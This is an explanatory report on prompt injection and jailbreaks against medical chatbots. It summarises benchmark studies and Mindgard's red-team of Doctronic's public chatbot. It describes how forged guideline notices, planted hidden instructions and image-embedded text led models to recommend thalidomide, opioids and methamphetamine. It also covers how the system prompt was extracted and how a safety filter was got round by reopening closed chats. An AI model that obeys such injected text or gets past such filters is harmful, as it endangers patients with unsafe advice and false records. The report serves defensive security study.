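# Hardening health-care AI chatbots against adversarial prompts, and verifying the safeguards their developers claim

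## How a health chatbot works and how an adversarial prompt changes it

A health chatbot talks with patients or clinicians about health, using a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Many only answer questions, some write notes for a doctor to sign, and a few can take actions such as refilling prescriptions. In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system handle routine prescription refills, according to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*. The system, made by the New York company Doctronic, runs under a trial agreement in which the state does not enforce some of its licensing rules. Utah approved three more health pilots in October 2026, and Vaidya reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026) that they could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

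Health chatbots make ordinary mistakes, as all medical software does. People can also change how a chatbot behaves by writing to it, a weakness that most medical software lacks. An adversarial prompt is text written to make a model break its instructions or give a false or unsafe answer. It may come from the user or from a document that the chatbot reads. Hardening a chatbot means making such text less likely to work, and less harmful when it does. Verifying a safeguard means checking that it exists and works, using evidence the developer does not control.

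### The parts, and one refill request

A language model takes text, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word), adds it to the text, and predicts again. Its predictions come from training on a vast body of writing that ends at a cutoff date. On its own, it keeps nothing between conversations and can only produce text, so the developer's ordinary software has to supply any memory or other functions.

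Before each answer, the chatbot's software assembles the context, which is everything the model reads. The context starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which the user normally never sees. The conversation so far comes next. A medical product may add the patient's record, notes stored from earlier conversations, and passages found by searching a library of guidelines or papers. Engineers call searching for passages and adding them to the context retrieval-augmented generation, and they use it to base answers on documents rather than on what the model learned in training. The software may also connect the model to other systems. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and another program carries it out by looking up a pharmacy record, saving a note or sending a prescription.

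The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes Doctronic's description of how a refill should work. Despite the word "draft", the parties signed it in October 2025. Suppose a woman takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has no refills left. She opens a web application, creates a free account and verifies her identity through an outside service. Doctronic must tell her that she is dealing with an AI, how it will use her data and where she can complain. She then photographs her old label or pill bottle. Image-recognition software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to her identity. If that fails, she cannot continue and gets an email address for technical support. Next, the system queries Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If it finds a newer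 prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

The chatbot then interviews her about the exact drug, dose and schedule, the condition she takes it for, whether it works, side effects, other medicines and supplements, recent illnesses and laboratory tests, allergies, and current symptoms. The system compares her answers with clinical guidelines. If a renewal fits them, it sends her pharmacy a renewal request for 30, 60 or 90 days of lisinopril, labeled as AI-generated. If her case is complicated or the information conflicts, it refers her to a physician, which is called escalation. The system may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, and it may renew only medicines on a fixed list, the formulary. In the pilot's first phase, a physician also approves every renewal before the pharmacy receives it, according to the Utah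 Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

The chatbot gets the patient's identity and dispensing history from outside the conversation, but it relies on her word for most of the rest. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) contrasts the Surescripts "fill record" with the "clinical narrative" in a full health record. Only the full record would reliably show whether her kidney function had fallen or a hospital doctor had stopped the drug last month. The office adds that pharmacists in most states already extend prescriptions on dispensing history alone, and that emergency doctors often work without the full record too. But it concedes that those settings have ways to compensate, such as a physical examination or a face-to-face conversation, that a typed exchange does not reproduce.

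A patient can lie to a health chatbot, as she can to a doctor, and the chatbot will then apply sound rules to false facts. Other adversarial prompts change the rules the chatbot applies.

### Why a model confuses instructions with data

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains the cause of prompt injection by starting from an older flaw in websites. In an SQL injection, a visitor types a database command into a form field, such as the box for a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by passing the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database cannot run the text as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no such separate channel. It receives the system prompt, the patient's message and the retrieved guideline as one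 sequence of tokens, and predicts what follows from all of them together.

Models usually follow their system prompts because developers mark outside text as data and train the models to give the system prompt priority. This makes a wrong continuation less likely but doesn't rule it out. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever close the gap as programmers did for databases. This is a judgement about how current models work, not a proof, but a developer who assumes otherwise takes a large risk. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that an outsider can trick into misusing its access.

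Retrieval makes the problem worse in medicine because developers add guidelines and papers so that the model will rely on them. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) observe in *MPIB*, a set of test cases for prompt injection in medicine, that systems using retrieval implicitly treat the retrieved text as trustworthy. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) adds that injected text in clinical language can sway treatment decisions or fabricate evidence.

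A model is also poorly placed to check whether an authority exists. It can compare the wording of a notice from a national medicines committee with patterns from its training, but a competent forgery will match them. If the notice is dated after the training cutoff, nothing in the training data can directly contradict it. Rejecting everything new would also be wrong, because real guidelines change. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that models cannot reliably tell authentic sources from fabricated ones when the forgery has the format of a proper abstract. MedCity News reported that the security company Mindgard used an invented authority against a Doctronic chatbot. A search tool helps only partly. It lets the model look for the committee, but any page it finds is added to the context and treated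 like the rest of the text there.

### Jailbreaks and injections

A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that makes a model drop its safety rules. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical example in which a user presents a request as fiction or education and gets unsafe advice that the model would otherwise refuse to give.

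Prompt injection is a broader term for any text that changes a model's behaviour when the system should have handled it as data. In direct injection, the user types the text. This might make a badly secured hospital assistant with access to records list other patients' diagnoses. Indirect injection arrives in a record, a web page or the output of a tool, so the person who receives the bad answer may have typed nothing unusual. A note imported from another clinic could contain a line meant for the summarising software rather than a doctor. A counterfeit guideline update could sit in a hospital's document library until a question about dosing retrieves it. Images can carry instructions too. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which planted instructions, some of them in images, made models markedly worse at detecting malignant lesions.

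One message can be both a jailbreak and a direct injection, because "jailbreak" describes the attacker's aim and "direct injection" describes how the attack reaches the chatbot. Attackers may also first get a chatbot to reveal its system prompt, since knowing the rules helps them write text to get around them.

### Who attacks, and who is hurt

The most obvious attacker is a user who wants an opioid, a larger dose of a drug, or a medicine that a doctor has stopped. This user mostly endangers himself, though the drugs may end up with someone else. A chatbot that only talks can give him a dosing schedule, while one connected to a pharmacy might get him the drug.

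Other users do not intend to attack the chatbot. A patient who believes that a supplement has cured her diabetes may keep arguing and citing half-remembered studies until the model agrees that she can stop taking her tablets. Language models tend to go along with their users, which researchers call sycophancy, and Goh and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this tendency. The patient's sincere messages can have much the same effect, and a policy aimed at malicious users will not catch them.

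It is worse when someone else has shaped the answer a patient sees. A relative who shares the patient's tablet or account could open a conversation, steer it, and leave it for the patient to continue. If the chatbot keeps notes between sessions, the steering could affect later conversations too. Software can also tamper with a conversation. In the *Vulnerability* study, Lee and colleagues simulated malicious code in a patient's browser that altered her message on its way to the model. They name compromised extensions and third-party plug-ins as realistic ways for such code to get in. The patient sees her own question and a confident reply, with no sign of the change. This attack does not fit well into the division between direct and indirect attacks, because the altered message arrives as the user's input but the user did not write it.

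Someone can plant text in a web page or a shared document without knowing any of the patients or opening the chatbot, and one planted document can reach every patient whose question retrieves it. A supplement seller has an obvious motive to do this. Several of the scenarios that Lee and colleagues tested involved the model recommending red ginseng to people with diabetes or high blood pressure, and even to people in cancer treatment.

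An adversarial prompt can mislead clinicians, who may then spread the error. A doctor who reads a chatbot's tidy summary before a visit may never look at the conversation or document behind it. If she copies a false allergy or a wrong dose into the record, the error becomes more credible because a doctor entered it, and the patient bears the harm.

### Words, records and actions

An attack can make the chatbot say something unsafe to the user, put false content in a record or note, or take an unauthorised action such as issuing a prescription. These outcomes cause harm in quite different ways and need quite different safeguards.

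Whether a chatbot's unsafe answer causes harm depends on what the user does with it. Someone who tricked the chatbot deliberately probably won't believe what it says about doses, but a patient has no reason to doubt the answer if the adversarial prompt came from their browser or a relative.

False content lasts longer in a record than in a conversation, and it reaches people who never saw the conversation. Software may rely on it too, since a note that one chatbot writes can later enter another chatbot's context.

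For an unauthorised action to happen, another program has to accept the model's request and carry it out, so the result depends on the permissions the developer granted and the checks that program applies. Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle relied on this when he told MedCity News that unsafe text "doesn't authorize a prescription". The distinction between text and action is sound in principle, but outsiders usually cannot see the code that determines whether a particular product observes it. Goh and colleagues use the term "excessive agency" for permissions beyond those a task strictly needs. David C advises developers to assume that, once a model's output drives tools, the worst case is an attacker using those tools directly.

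One outcome of an attack can also lead to another. In a refill system, a false statement that a patient's blood tests are normal remains only text until the system stores it as a fact and a renewal decision depends on it.

### What is different about medicine

Most of this would also apply to a chatbot that sells train tickets, but its customers would discover a wrong departure time at the station. The effects of a wrong dose of thyroid hormone may take weeks to appear, and the patient may attribute them to her illness. *MPIB*, by Lee and colleagues, notes that answers under prompt injection can be plausible, polite and well structured while recommending an incorrect dose or playing down emergency symptoms. Such answers may keep the professional tone and the usual disclaimers, so a check for overtly harmful language can miss them. Most patients, unlike clinicians, lack the training to notice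 the errors.

Refusing whenever there is doubt doesn't make a chatbot safe either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. A refill chatbot can affect only part of that. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Pavelle himself attributed about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, including the cost of medicines. In the pilot's first five months, the system declined to renew in 28% of cases, and the physicians who reviewed its clinical escalations judged 31% of them overly cautious. The sample was small and the reviewers work for Doctronic, so the exact share deserves little weight. An overly cautious escalation mostly just delays patients, because they still reach a physician, but a chatbot that simply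 refused could leave them without the drug.

Dangerous subjects are a routine part of medicine. A nurse, a cancer patient and a person with an addiction may ask about oxycodone in the same words, and a parent may ask how much paracetamol is poisonous because a child has just swallowed some. In the *Vulnerability* study, Lee and colleagues tested three small commercial models, all since superseded. In control conversations about opioids, which involved no attack, 10 of 36 follow-up answers repeated mildly inappropriate recommendations. They attributed this to opioids' legitimate role in pain management, which the training data reflect. An attacker who asks for an opioid therefore starts with a request that a doctor might properly grant for another patient.

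## How often attacks on medical chatbots succeed in tests

Researchers report that attacks on medical questions succeed from under 10% to 100% of the time. The success rate is the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted, so it depends on what the researchers let the attacker do and which outputs they count as successes. Almost all the figures are for general-purpose models without the identity checks, drug lists and reviewing doctors that a product like Doctronic's uses. The newest models in these tests came out in early 2026, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

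### Attackers who control the messages or the instructions

In the *Vulnerability* study, published in *JAMA Network Open* in December 2025, Lee and colleagues reported that 94.4% of their attacks succeeded. In each of the 12 scenarios they wrote, the attack promoted a treatment. Besides red ginseng, these included oxycodone for a cough and thalidomide, a drug notorious for causing birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

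Every dialogue had six turns. The simulated patient described a complaint, the conversation moved on to an assessment, and the patient asked for treatment. The model made its main recommendation at turn four, answered a safety question at turn five and gave follow-up advice at turn six. In the attacked dialogues, software added text to the patient's message at turn three. In the less dangerous scenarios, this text used the patient's situation to make the unsafe treatment look reasonable, and in the most dangerous ones it cited forged meta-analyses or guidelines. An attack succeeded if the model recommended the unsafe treatment at turn four.

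The team ran each scenario three times, with and without the attack, on three small models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked dialogues and in 4 of 108 controls (3.7%). GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite made it in every attacked dialogue. Claude 3 Haiku made it in 30 of 36, refusing to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts and oxycodone in three other dialogues.

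All 27 attacks in the moderate-harm scenarios succeeded. The article reports that 33 of 36 attacks succeeded in the extremely high-harm scenarios and 42 of 45 in the high-harm ones. These two labels seem to be swapped, because the article lists five extremely harmful scenarios and four highly harmful ones, which at nine runs each would make 45 and 36 attacks. The discrepancy matters little, since both rates exceed 90%.

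The unsafe advice was still present at turn six, after the question about safety, in 75 of 108 dialogues (69.4%). It persisted in 41 of 45 dialogues about ginseng but only 18 of 36 about opioids. Similar advice sometimes appeared in the opioid controls, so the attack accounts for only part of the opioid figure.

In October 2025 the team tried a refined attack on three flagship models of the time. They inserted hidden instructions before the patient's first message and ran only the thalidomide scenario, five times per model. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four. In the remaining run, Sonnet took up the planted content and then corrected itself. No control run produced the recommendation. The models' safety training did not rule out a disastrous answer, but fifteen runs of one scenario can't establish how often they fail in general. Haiku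 had refused to recommend thalidomide every time, but it had faced a different version of the attack, so these results don't show that Sonnet was more vulnerable.

The attacker in this study also has a lot of power. Malicious code that can rewrite a patient's outgoing message could probably rewrite the reply on her screen too, and then even a perfectly robust model would not protect her. The experiment is better evidence of how models respond to forged studies than of how likely this kind of attack is.

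In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker even more access, letting them control the instructions that accompany a real patient's notes. With normal instructions, GPT-4o recommended vaccination for 88% of patients and a dangerous drug combination for 1%. With malicious instructions, the figures were 6% and 61%. GPT-4 changed at least as much, and the newer models in the study were no more robust than the older ones. This test mostly measures how closely a model follows its instructions, whoever writes them. The results matter if a hostile employee or supplier can edit a system prompt, but a patient using the chatbot does not start with that access.

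### Attackers who supply a claim, a document or an image

Most attackers can do less, perhaps only getting a single false claim into what the model reads. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much damage one such claim does. It used 10,932 multiple-choice questions from five existing sets, several of them based on medical exams. Each model first answered the question as written. The researchers then added one false sentence supporting a particular wrong option, such as an invented threshold or an invented exception to a rule, and asked again. An attack succeeded if a right answer became wrong.

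Across 11 model configurations, 51.5% of attacks succeeded, and average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. The flagship models differed a good deal:

| Model | Attack success, less reasoning | Attack success, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.6% | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.6% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7% | 65.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the unaltered questions, so medical knowledge did not make a model resistant to attack. Letting the models reason for longer helped two of the three slightly and made the third slightly worse.

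The apparent source of the claim mattered far more. Claims attributed to a guideline or a hospital document succeeded in 69.5% of cases and plain statements with no source in 65.2%, but claims presented as the patient's own belief succeeded in only 18.5%. That is mildly reassuring about the patient who sincerely believes in her supplement, although the test did not include the long argument she might have with a chatbot. The high rate for unsourced statements may partly come from the exam format, since candidates are supposed to treat what a question states as true and a model can reasonably treat an added sentence the same way. Reviewers also judged that the original answer stayed correct in only 84.3% of the items they checked, so some of the answers scored as wrong may be defensible.

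Attacks succeeded much less often when the models also had contrary evidence. When the researchers supplied a true statement for the right option alongside false ones for all the others, the attacks' success rate fell to 18.7% on average and below 10% for the stronger commercial models. On the hardest set of questions, giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a web search tool cut the rate from 81.5% to 16.1%. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still failed in 40.7% of cases with the same tool.

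*MPIB*, by a different team of Lee and colleagues at Seoul National University, uses planted instructions as well as false facts. Of its 9,697 cases, 1,226 are attacks, and the rest are harmless or borderline questions. The attacker's text is in the user's question in 644 cases (direct attacks) and in a retrieved document in 582 (indirect attacks). The team set aside about a tenth of the cases for testing, and its reported percentages imply that each model faced 67 direct and 64 indirect attacks. An AI judge graded the harm in each answer from 0 to 4, and an attack counted as successful if the grade was 2 or more.

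The team tested 13 open-weight models, including versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, but no commercial flagship. With no added defence, direct attacks succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases and indirect ones in 53% to 92%. Training on medical text did not reliably protect models. Direct attacks succeeded least often against the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma, but they succeeded every time against Meditron 7B, another medical model. Indirect attacks succeeded most often against MMed-Llama 3, also a medical model.

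Goh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on malignant lesions, reported in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used scans, photographs and tissue slides from 18 patients with confirmed cancers and planted an instruction to report a healthy organ. They put the instruction in the typed request, in the image or in the image before it, sometimes in lettering too small or faint for a person to notice. GPT-4o missed 22% of lesions without the attack and 89% with it. The miss rate rose from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core. Faint lettering worked about as well as bold lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core but much less well on the two Claude models.

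All four models are now obsolete, and newer image models have been studied less. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) lists two other 2025 studies that attacked models reading radiology images. The large tests of 2026 used only text.

### Attackers who can try again

A real attacker who fails can reword the message. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, using software that attacked each model over up to five rounds. The attack was adaptive, meaning that the software used each answer to choose its next change. It had six kinds of change to choose from, including irrelevant stories, misleading hints and reversed questions.

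The team attacked each model on 100 exam questions it had answered correctly. Across 16 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, the attacks turned a median of 94% of the right answers wrong. The most resistant model, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed on 69%. Reversing the question, the most effective single kind of change, worked in about 60% of cases on average, so combining changes and trying again raised the success rate considerably.

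Some of these changes make a question harder without making it deceptive. A model that answers wrongly when asked which of four drugs is *not* the treatment has made an error, but nobody has persuaded it to give unsafe advice. The second part of the study, in which the six best models answered open questions, is closer to a patient's conversation. Physicians had written rules for grading the answers, such as a rule that the answer must send the patient to an emergency department. In 76% of cases on average, the attacks got a model to break a rule it had first followed.

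The number of tries a study allows can even change which model looks safer. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is the evidence behind reports that open-weight models match commercial ones at diagnosis but fail under deliberate pressure. The study gave 47 admission notes from Chinese hospitals to the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of GPT-4o in Microsoft's Copilot, and each got 30 diagnoses fully right. The researchers then asked the models to write false medical statements with supporting references. When a model refused, they tried up to three more times with two common kinds of jailbreak.

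DeepSeek-R1 eventually complied in 49 of 50 cases and the Copilot model in 35. But on the first, plain request, the Copilot model complied in 19 cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 12, so DeepSeek-R1 would have looked safer if testing had stopped there. The seven models together produced 36% of their false statements without a jailbreak.

The paper came out in November 2026, but the researchers questioned the models in February and March 2025. The task also differs from giving medical advice, because the person asking wants false text and knows it is false, so the result is more relevant to the mass production of health misinformation than to what these models would tell a patient. A few of the topics, such as whether coffee is bad for the heart, have no clear right answer.

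### Why the rates cannot be compared

| Test | What the attacker controls | Attempts per case | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, *Vulnerability* | the patient's message in transit | one fixed attack, run three times | unsafe recommendation at turn four |
| Yang and colleagues, 2025 | the instructions sent with a patient's notes | one | recommendation differs from the one without the attack |
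| Zhou and colleagues | one false sentence in the question | one | right answer becomes wrong |
| Lee and colleagues, *MPIB* | text in the question or in a retrieved document | one | harm grade of 2 or more out of 4 |
| Clusmann and colleagues | text in the request or an image | one fixed attack, run three times | rise in the share of missed lesions |
| Pan and colleagues | the question, reworded after each answer | up to five | right answer becomes wrong, or a grading rule broken |
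| Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek study | the user's own request | up to four | model writes the false statement |

Success rates on the same data can differ by tens of percentage points depending on how success is defined. In *MPIB*, indirect attacks on Qwen 2.5 32B succeeded in 59.4% of cases, but in only 1.6% if success means serious harm (a grade of 3 or more). The model's answers to these attacks were often somewhat wrong or misleading but hardly ever dangerous. The threshold matters much less for direct attacks, because most of the bad answers were seriously harmful.

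Studies also differ in how they treat errors that models make without an attack. Clusmann and colleagues subtract the lesions that a model misses anyway, which reduces GPT-4o's 89% to an attack success rate of 67%. The *Vulnerability* study reports results for attacked and control dialogues side by side without subtracting. Zhou and colleagues, like Pan and colleagues, use only questions that the model first answered correctly. This removes errors of knowledge, but a model may still change its answer at random when asked again. In *MedMisBench*, about six percentage points of the 51.5% were switches to a wrong option other than the one the false sentence supported.

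Marking against an answer key is cheap and consistent, but it doesn't show whether an error is harmless or fatal. Zhou and colleagues had a panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and researchers review 89 answers that three strong configurations gave under attack. The panel judged that 34 of them (38.2%) were wrong, drew on the false claim and could cause serious harm. But 75 of the 89 answers (84%) were wrong, a higher share than even Gemini 3.1 Pro's 70% under attack across the whole benchmark. The sample seems to contain more failures than usual, so 38.2% should not be taken as the chance that an attack does serious harm.

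An AI judge can grade thousands of answers for harm, but it makes errors. In *MPIB*, 27% of the judge's verdicts on attacks were unreadable, and the team counted them all as unsafe. That is a cautious choice for a safety test, but it inflates the harm rates, and does so unevenly, since a model with a serious-harm rate of 1.6% can have had almost no unreadable verdicts. The judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, also helped to build the test cases and was one of the 13 models tested. Two medical experts who graded 300 answers agreed well with each other, which shows that people can apply the scale consistently but not that the AI judge does. Other AI judges agreed with Qwen in 75% to 79% of cases on whether an indirect attack had caused serious harm.

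Even multiple-choice answers sometimes cannot be scored. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reuses 8,627 of the *MedMisBench* questions and adds a condition in which the prompt names a wrong option but gives no false evidence. In that condition, the small model R1-14B gave no readable answer in 6.4% of runs, while GPT-5.4 had a negligible share of unreadable answers. Dropping these runs instead of counting them as failures makes little difference to a flagship model's results but a noticeable difference to a small model's.

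Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies, because the attack, the scoring and the judge stay the same. The *MedMisBench* results support the conclusion that GPT-5.4 resisted false claims better than Gemini 3.1 Pro in that test. But GPT-5.4's 36% there and GPT-5's five failures in five runs in the *Vulnerability* study do not show that OpenAI fixed the problem between the two releases.

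### Tests and ordinary use

Chang and colleagues examined how closely tests of this kind resemble clinical work. They searched the literature up to September 2025 and found 33 studies of how altered or misleading input affects medical language models. Only 11 used questions or tasks that a clinician might plausibly put to a model in routine practice, while 19 did not and three were mixed. Fifteen of the 19 were classed as unrealistic because they involved deceptive intent. Chang and colleagues include both the *Vulnerability* study (then a preprint) and the image study by Clusmann and colleagues in this group.

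The attacks can still be realistic. The criterion concerns clinicians doing their jobs, who have little reason to deceive their own software, but a patient who wants oxycodone or someone who sells ginseng does have a reason. Chang and colleagues call such stress tests essential for finding weaknesses, but object to treating the results as evidence of how a model performs in everyday use. They are right, because an attack success rate is the chance of failure once somebody attacks, and none of these studies measured how often that happens. In *MPIB*, the rate for indirect attacks also applies only once the poisoned document has reached the model, which in practice depends on the search system and on who can add documents to the library.

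Some tests cover more than deliberate attacks. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, a set of 1,000 questions about fairness, privacy, truthfulness, and resistance to errors and manipulation. All 16 models tested did better on ordinary medical knowledge than on these questions. Five medical professionals who answered 200 of the questions scored higher than the average of four of the models, with especially wide margins on fairness and resisting manipulation.

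The news report does not name the models, but the work goes back to a preprint by Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), *Ensuring Safety and Trust*. The preprint also used five experts and 200 questions, and it compared the experts with GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B and Meditron 70B. The published comparison probably uses the same four models, in which case the October 2026 headline concerns models from 2024 or earlier. The weakest scores were for racial equity, which is a serious fault but unrelated to adversarial prompts.

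Evidence on complete medical products is even scarcer. Chang and colleagues list a study of AtlasGPT, an assistant for neurosurgeons, but the large tests of 2026 mostly used models without the surrounding product. A product may resist attacks better than its underlying model because it adds search, filters and fixed rules, or worse because it reads more documents and holds longer conversations. Only attacking the product itself can show which is true, and Mindgard's work on Doctronic is one of the few public examples involving a chatbot that patients use.

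## A red-team report on Doctronic, and the answers to it

The Utah Department of Commerce announced the refill pilot on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. Three days later Mindgard, a London security company that grew out of Lancaster University, began red-teaming Doctronic's chatbot, attacking it in good faith to find its weaknesses. Mindgard tested the public chatbot, which gives health advice to anyone who opens the website, not the system that renews prescriptions in Utah. Most of the argument since then has been about how much that difference matters.

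### What Mindgard found

*Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*, which Mindgard published on 3 March, describes how researchers got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt. They then gave it fake official notices, including one in the name of the Utah office that supervises the pilot, and it accepted them as true.

The researchers extracted nine system prompts, about sixty pages in total. One was for a "care coordinator" that receives each patient, and the other eight were for the specialist "experts" to which it can pass the conversation. After reading the false notices, the chatbot treated COVID-19 vaccines as suspended. It recommended methamphetamine for social withdrawal and produced a 25-step procedure for making the drug. Mindgard withheld the procedure and said it lacked the expertise to judge whether the chemistry was right.

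The finding that drew the most attention concerned OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone. The researchers invented a patient with chronic back pain and asked for a consultation with a physician. Before such a visit, the chatbot writes a SOAP note, a standard clinical form for recording the patient's account, the findings, an assessment and a plan. The note recommended 30 milligrams every 12 hours, three times the usual level for most adults according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*. It did not indicate that the dose had come from the patient's side of the conversation. Doctronic sends these notes to the doctor before the video call, and its instructions to the chatbot give the wait for a doctor as 10 to 15 minutes.

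The note recommended starting the invented patient on OxyContin at triple the standard dose. Mindgard and Axios both described this as tripling a patient's dose, but he was not already taking the drug. The Utah system is allowed to renew only existing prescriptions, so it would have had no OxyContin prescription to renew.

Two other findings got less attention. Doctronic's software stored the note and added it to the chatbot's instructions in later chats as medical history, so the next conversation started with the false dose already included. The public chatbot had a safety filter that closed a conversation when it became harmful, but a user could return to the closed conversation through an ordinary feature of the website and continue it.

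Mindgard sells AI security testing and gains from alarming results. But Doctronic has not disputed that its chatbot produced the text, so this interest is more reason to doubt Mindgard's framing than the findings themselves. For example, Mindgard wrote that Utah allowed AI to renew prescriptions "without direct human involvement", although physicians were approving every renewal at the time. It also asserted, without reporting a test of either claim, that the attack would work with any medicine and that the big companies' chatbots would be less likely to give the methamphetamine advice.

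The report doesn't include a success rate either, so readers cannot tell whether the attacks worked every time or whether the screenshots show the best of many attempts. Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, told Axios that such targets were "some of the easiest things that I've broken". That suggests few attempts failed, but it is a professional's impression rather than a measurement.

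### Thirty-nine days from first contact to publication

Mindgard published its record of the correspondence with Doctronic:

| Date in 2026 | What happened, by Mindgard's account |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Mindgard starts testing and finds the weaknesses. |
| 23 January | Mindgard asks Doctronic's support desk how to report them. A named person replies the same day, receives a document setting out the findings, and says that Doctronic has passed it to an internal team. |
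| 25 January | An automatic message closes the support ticket. |
| 27 January | Mindgard writes that the problem remains and that it intends to publish. |
| 29 January | Another automatic message closes the ticket again. |
| 3 March | Mindgard publishes. |

A person at Doctronic answered the first message within hours, a detail that Axios left out. After that, nobody told Mindgard whether the company had reproduced the attacks, disputed them or planned to act on them. Pavelle told Axios that Doctronic took security research seriously and welcomed responsible disclosure, which is hard to reconcile with a support system that twice closed the report without an answer. Doctronic may have worked on the problem internally during those weeks, but it has not published its own version of events.

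Mindgard's conduct is open to some criticism too. It waited two weeks after finding the weaknesses to contact Doctronic, and its timeline lists no attempt to reach the company between 27 January and publication. The timeline also lists no contact with the Utah office, though Mindgard says it shared its findings with "the relevant parties".

Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* contradicts itself, so it is little help in judging the publication date. One passage sets a deadline of 90 days after the first attempt at private disclosure, and another sets publication at 30 days after Mindgard's initial report. Mindgard published after 39 days, which satisfies only the shorter period. It also printed the false notices in full, so anyone could copy them, while maintaining that the flaws were still there. It could have shown the results without printing the full notices.

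### "Every language model does this"

Doctronic's co-chief executives, Pavelle and the surgeon Adam Oskowitz, answered the report mainly through Axios and MedCity News. They said Mindgard had uncovered no new risk, because all language models have this weakness and the field already knew about it.

They are right about the cause, and Mindgard agrees. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, told MedCity News that the result was more an indictment of the whole industry than of Doctronic. Other products have failed in similar ways. The Otago Daily Times' *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise* describes Mindgard's attack on Heidi, a tool that writes up doctors' consultations. After the researchers changed its system prompt, Heidi gave diagnostic advice, which it was not supposed to do, and a guide to stealing a patient's identity. *Don’t Believe Everything Medical AI Tells You* (Bunch,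 2026) summarises research in which models passed on medical falsehoods, especially those in formal or authoritative language, which is roughly what happened to Doctronic's chatbot.

But a common weakness doesn't produce the same results everywhere. In the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, some flagship models resisted false claims much better than others. Developers also choose which model to buy and what to build around it. Users could get around the filter because of a fault in the website, of a kind that programmers fix routinely, and not because of how language models work.

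The argument also counts against Doctronic, because if the company knew before January that false notices can mislead any model, it had good reason to expect this on a public medical site. Garraghan argued that the same flaw matters more in a chatbot that gives medical advice than in one that answers questions about music.

### "It was a single session"

Pavelle told MedCity News that the unsafe text appeared "during a single session" and did not change how the system worked for any other user. The claim about other users is accurate. Mindgard did not alter the underlying model, reported no effect on anyone else's account, and wrote that the false notices compromised only the conversation in which the researchers entered them.

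The first half is wrong about the SOAP notes. SC Media's *Healthcare AI vulnerable to prompt injection, security experts warn*, which summarises coverage by The Register, correctly reports that most of the manipulation ended with the session but that changes could persist through the notes. Pavelle's answer, at least as MedCity News reported it, did not address the notes.

This persistence matters most when someone other than the person who manipulated the chatbot reads its answer. A relative with access to a patient's account could have planted a false dose and deleted the conversation, and the patient would have seen no trace of tampering in her next chat. Mindgard demonstrated the persistence with its own test accounts, and there is no sign that anyone has done this to a real patient.

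Even where the effect does end with the session, one session is long enough to read a procedure for making methamphetamine.

### "Text doesn't authorise a prescription"

The company's strongest point is that making a chatbot say something doesn't make a pharmacy dispense a drug. Pavelle said that a researcher might get the chatbot to claim that it would change a prescription, just as he could get one to say that red is green, "but it's not actually doing it". Mindgard's findings don't contradict this. The researchers neither requested nor received any prescriptions, and they did not try to reach the software that issues them, so headlines about a hacked prescribing bot went further than the evidence.

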